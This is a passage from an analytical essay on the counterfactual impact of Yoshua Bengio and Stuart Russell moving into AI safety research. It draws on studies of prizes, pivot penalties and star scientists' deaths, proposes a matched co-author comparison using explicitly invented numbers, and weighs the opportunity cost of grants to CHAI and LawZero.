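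This predicts a small penalty for Russell, who had worked on inverse reinforcement learning since about 2000 and moved only a short way to the assistance game. Bengio moved further, so his safety papers should have less impact than the papers he would otherwise have written. The measure may underestimate how far he moved, because safety papers cite many of the same conferences as other machine learning papers. An anonymous reviewer in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) similarly questioned the use of journals instead of fields. The reviewer also suggested other explanations for the penalty, such as the timing of rewards, and thought the benefits of changing subject needed more study. Bengio's fame could also hide a penalty, by bringing his papers citations that a less famous newcomer wouldn't get.

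Borjas and Doran (2013), in *Prizes and Productivity*, compared 47 winners of the Fields Medal with 43 contenders, who had won other major prizes and whose early work was widely cited. The medal goes every four years to mathematicians under 40. Many of the contenders missed it through bad luck. Oded Schramm, for example, would almost certainly have won in 2002 if he had not been born about three weeks too early to be eligible.

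The medallists and the contenders both published about 3.4 papers a year before they turned 40. After the medal, the medallists' annual output fell by 24% relative to the contenders'. They also took on slightly fewer students, and their papers were less likely to be among the most cited. The share of papers far from their usual subjects rose from about 5% in both groups before the medal to 10% for the contenders and 25% for the medallists afterwards.

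Borjas and Doran worked out roughly how much of the decline came from wandering:

1. At about four papers a year, an extra 15% in unfamiliar fields is 0.6 papers a year.
2. A paper in an unfamiliar field takes about 0.2 years longer to write.
3. The cost is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 years of work per year, or 12% of the medallist's time, which is half of the 24% decline.

We would therefore expect a laureate like Bengio to publish less, train fewer students and work more outside his original field. His move into AI safety and his years of work on government reports fit that pattern. Russell has no comparable prize, but his famous textbook and secure post may give him the same freedom.

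The comparison is weak in several ways. Bengio was in his fifties when he shared the Turing Award. Mathematicians need little equipment, but fame can bring a computer scientist the money for a laboratory. Borjas and Doran warn that prizes might raise output in fields where research needs such resources, and they cite a study of a prize for young economists that found a rise. More importantly, scientists did not come to worry about AI through an accident of birth. Bengio changed course because he had changed his mind, and a laureate who did that might have written different papers even without founding anything.

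A decline in papers is not always a loss, either. After winning the Fields Medal, Stephen Smale surprised a young physicist by saying he was working on oscillators, a topic for beginners. He went on to build the mathematical foundations of chaos theory.

### What happens to everyone else

If a founder's own output usually falls, most of the contribution has to come through other people. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) looked for this kind of effect in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*. They took 11,539 topics on which a scientific prizewinner had published at least ten papers, and matched each with five topics in the same discipline that had grown at the same rate for the previous ten years.

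Ten years after the prize, the winners' topics had 40% more papers than the matched topics, 37% more newcomers and 47% more of the discipline's most-cited scientists. Nearly half of the newcomers were publishing for the first time. Funding didn't explain the difference, according to a check on American medical grants. Growth varied a lot between topics, though, and only 60% of the winners' topics outgrew their matches.

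Bengio's Turing Award honoured his work on neural networks, so the prediction implies that it should have helped the topic he now fears. His support can help safety in the same way only if a laureate's change of mind works like a prize for the new subject. Russell's case is a little closer, since young researchers see a new centre at Berkeley, like a prize, as a sign that a topic has a future.

A 40% increase, the full effect of a prize, would have raised safety's share of conference papers from 1.5% to 2.1% in 2024, when the actual share was 4.2%, and that effect took ten years to build up. Unless the scientists' warnings were several times as powerful as a typical prize, something else caused most of the increase. Jin and colleagues also don't claim that prizes cause growth. Prize committees may be good at spotting topics that are about to grow, and Bengio and Russell may have been good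 at it too.

Eminent scientists can also keep other researchers out of their fields. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined 452 leading life scientists who died while still active. They compared the 3,076 narrow subfields these scientists had worked in with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive. After a death, the star's former collaborators published less in the subfield, but people who had never worked with the star published more. That increase was 8.6% in an early version of the study. The new papers came mostly from outsiders and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

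Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the stars, who didn't seem to have blocked rivals by controlling grants or journals. In some subfields, outsiders stayed away even after the star's death, particularly where the star's close colleagues could still influence who got funded or published.

If the same is true in AI, a famous scientist's arrival could discourage people with different ideas about safety, and outsiders would otherwise have done some of the work credited to the scientist's circle. There is little sign that Russell had this effect. Ryan Carey criticized the off-switch argument within about a year, and others have continued to criticize it since. Scientist AI is too new to judge, but because LawZero is hiring, a safety researcher who thinks the approach is hopeless might hesitate to say so.

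The analogy is loose because losing a star to death and gaining one through an institutional move may not have opposite effects. Bengio is also still alive and can defend his old field. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences where people collaborate differently, and life scientists work in small, fairly separate clusters that have no obvious equivalent in machine learning.

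### A comparison someone could run

These studies do supply a method. Azoulay's team separated people who had worked with the star from people who hadn't, and Jin's team matched topics on their past growth. Someone could combine the two for Bengio:

1. List everyone who wrote a paper with him between 2018 and 2022, leaving out those who already worked mainly on safety.
2. Match each of them with a researcher who never worked with him but has the same speciality, career length and citations, and whose share of safety papers was the same in each year before 2023.
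3. Count both groups' safety papers before and after 2023, ignoring any that Bengio co-wrote.
4. Subtract the change in the matched group from the change among his co-authors.

The table shows how this might come out, with invented numbers.

| Group | Safety share, 2020–2022 | Safety share, 2024–2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's co-authors | 2% | 14% | +12 points |
| Matched researchers | 2% | 9% | +7 points |

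In a before-and-after comparison, Bengio would get credit for a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of his co-authors' papers that are about safety. The matched group suggests that 7 of those points would have come without him, which leaves 5. If his co-authors published 2,000 papers in the later period, his effect would be 100 extra safety papers rather than 240.

A five-point difference between the groups could be due to chance. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points and each group had 100 people, the margin of error would be about 5.5 points. With 400 people in each group, it would fall to about 2.8. Bengio probably has enough co-authors for this, but Russell may not.

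A bigger problem is that Bengio's fame also influences people in the comparison group. Suppose his public warnings raised the safety share by 3 points in both groups. His true effect on his co-authors would then be 8 points, but the subtraction would still give 5. The comparison measures his influence through personal contact but misses most of the influence he had by making the subject respectable. A low result would therefore not rule out a large overall effect. Adding a third group, of people who had worked with his co-authors but not with him, would show whether the effect faded with distance.

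Yann LeCun's co-authors would make a good check, because he shared the Turing Award with Bengio but has publicly dismissed Bengio's fears of catastrophe. If LeCun's co-authors had also moved towards safety by 5 points more than their matches, the cause would probably be something common to people around famous deep-learning researchers, such as early access to good models. The check isn't perfect, since LeCun's scepticism may have put some of his colleagues off safety work.

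For Russell, the dividing year would be 2016. One comparison could follow doctoral students who were already studying AI at Berkeley and similar students at other leading departments. Another could compare inverse reinforcement learning with topics that had grown at the same rate until then. Hardly anyone published on safety before 2016, so counting how many people ever took up safety research would be better than comparing shares of papers.

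### Would the money have done more elsewhere?

Even work that nobody else would have done has an opportunity cost, which is what the same money and people would have produced in their next best use.

Open Philanthropy considered part of this question before it gave CHAI its first grant. Russell had about $2.1 million from other sources, much of it spread over ten years, and most of it was already committed or soon would be. He had applied to the US National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million, but would not hear back until some months into 2017 at the earliest. Open Philanthropy understood that he wouldn't announce a centre without substantial new money, and knew of no other funder likely to provide that money soon.

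If that was right, the centre would not have existed in 2016 without the grant, though it might have been founded later. But this supports Open Philanthropy's counterfactual contribution as much as Russell's. Because the centre needed both, either can be credited with all of it.

The alternatives were also poor in 2016, when few established academics worked on catastrophic risk, but they soon improved. In December 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Jacob Steinhardt, a much younger professor at Berkeley, $1,111,000 over three years (about $370,000 a year) to pay students to work on robustness and related subjects, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CHAI in 2021 with $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year.

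In the 2025 staff estimates, Steinhardt's group had nine people and CHAI had 10, or 18 by the CHAI member's correction. CHAI's annual grant was more than six times as large, for at most twice as many people. These figures can't establish whether the famous scientist's group used its money less well, because both groups have other donors, the grants and staff estimates come from different years, and CHAI also runs a large annual workshop. A fair comparison would need each group's full budget and a judgment of its results.

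Open Philanthropy had the impression that universities often struggle to pay flexibly for technical and administrative help, so it also funded an outside charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, to provide CHAI with these services. Some of CHAI's own money went to hiring people who already worked in the field. Its first research scientist, Andrew Critch, came from MIRI, according to Timelines. He may have done better work at Berkeley, but he would have worked on AI risk either way.

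Hardly any of this grant money paid for attention. Longterm Wiki also lists *Press Shop — Support for Human Compatible*, a $17,000 grant to a firm that publicised Russell's book. Open Philanthropy's two main grants to CHAI and a $200,000 supplement for students and postdocs come to $17.7 million, about a thousand times as much. The publicity was well worth its cost if it brought even one good researcher into the field.

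Doubling the annual grant suggests that Open Philanthropy was satisfied with the centre's first years. However, its published explanation said only that the money would let CHAI expand its research and student training, and cited no results. The announcements also aren't independent evaluations, because Berkeley staff reviewed them before publication. The 2016–2020 bibliography was meant to help donors compare safety organisations, but its compilers left the quality of the papers out of their criteria because they found it too hard to assess.

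LawZero has to meet a higher standard than CHAI did, because donors now have many more groups to choose from. The US$35 million it had raised by August 2025 would have paid for about 31 grants the size of Steinhardt's. Whether safety research lost anything depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that LawZero gets 20 useful results from a sum that would have produced 30 in other safety groups. If donors would otherwise have given those groups 90% of the money, the field has given up 27 results to get 20, but if they would have given only 20%, it has given up 6.

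Open Philanthropy's money is probably close to the first case, since Open Philanthropy was already funding many other safety groups. The C$300 million from Canada and Germany is probably closer to the second. Canada's AI minister defended it partly as a way to build the country's own AI capacity, and a government with that aim could easily have spent it on data centres. LawZero could therefore be a poor choice for a donor who cares only about safety and still be a good use of a government's technology budget.
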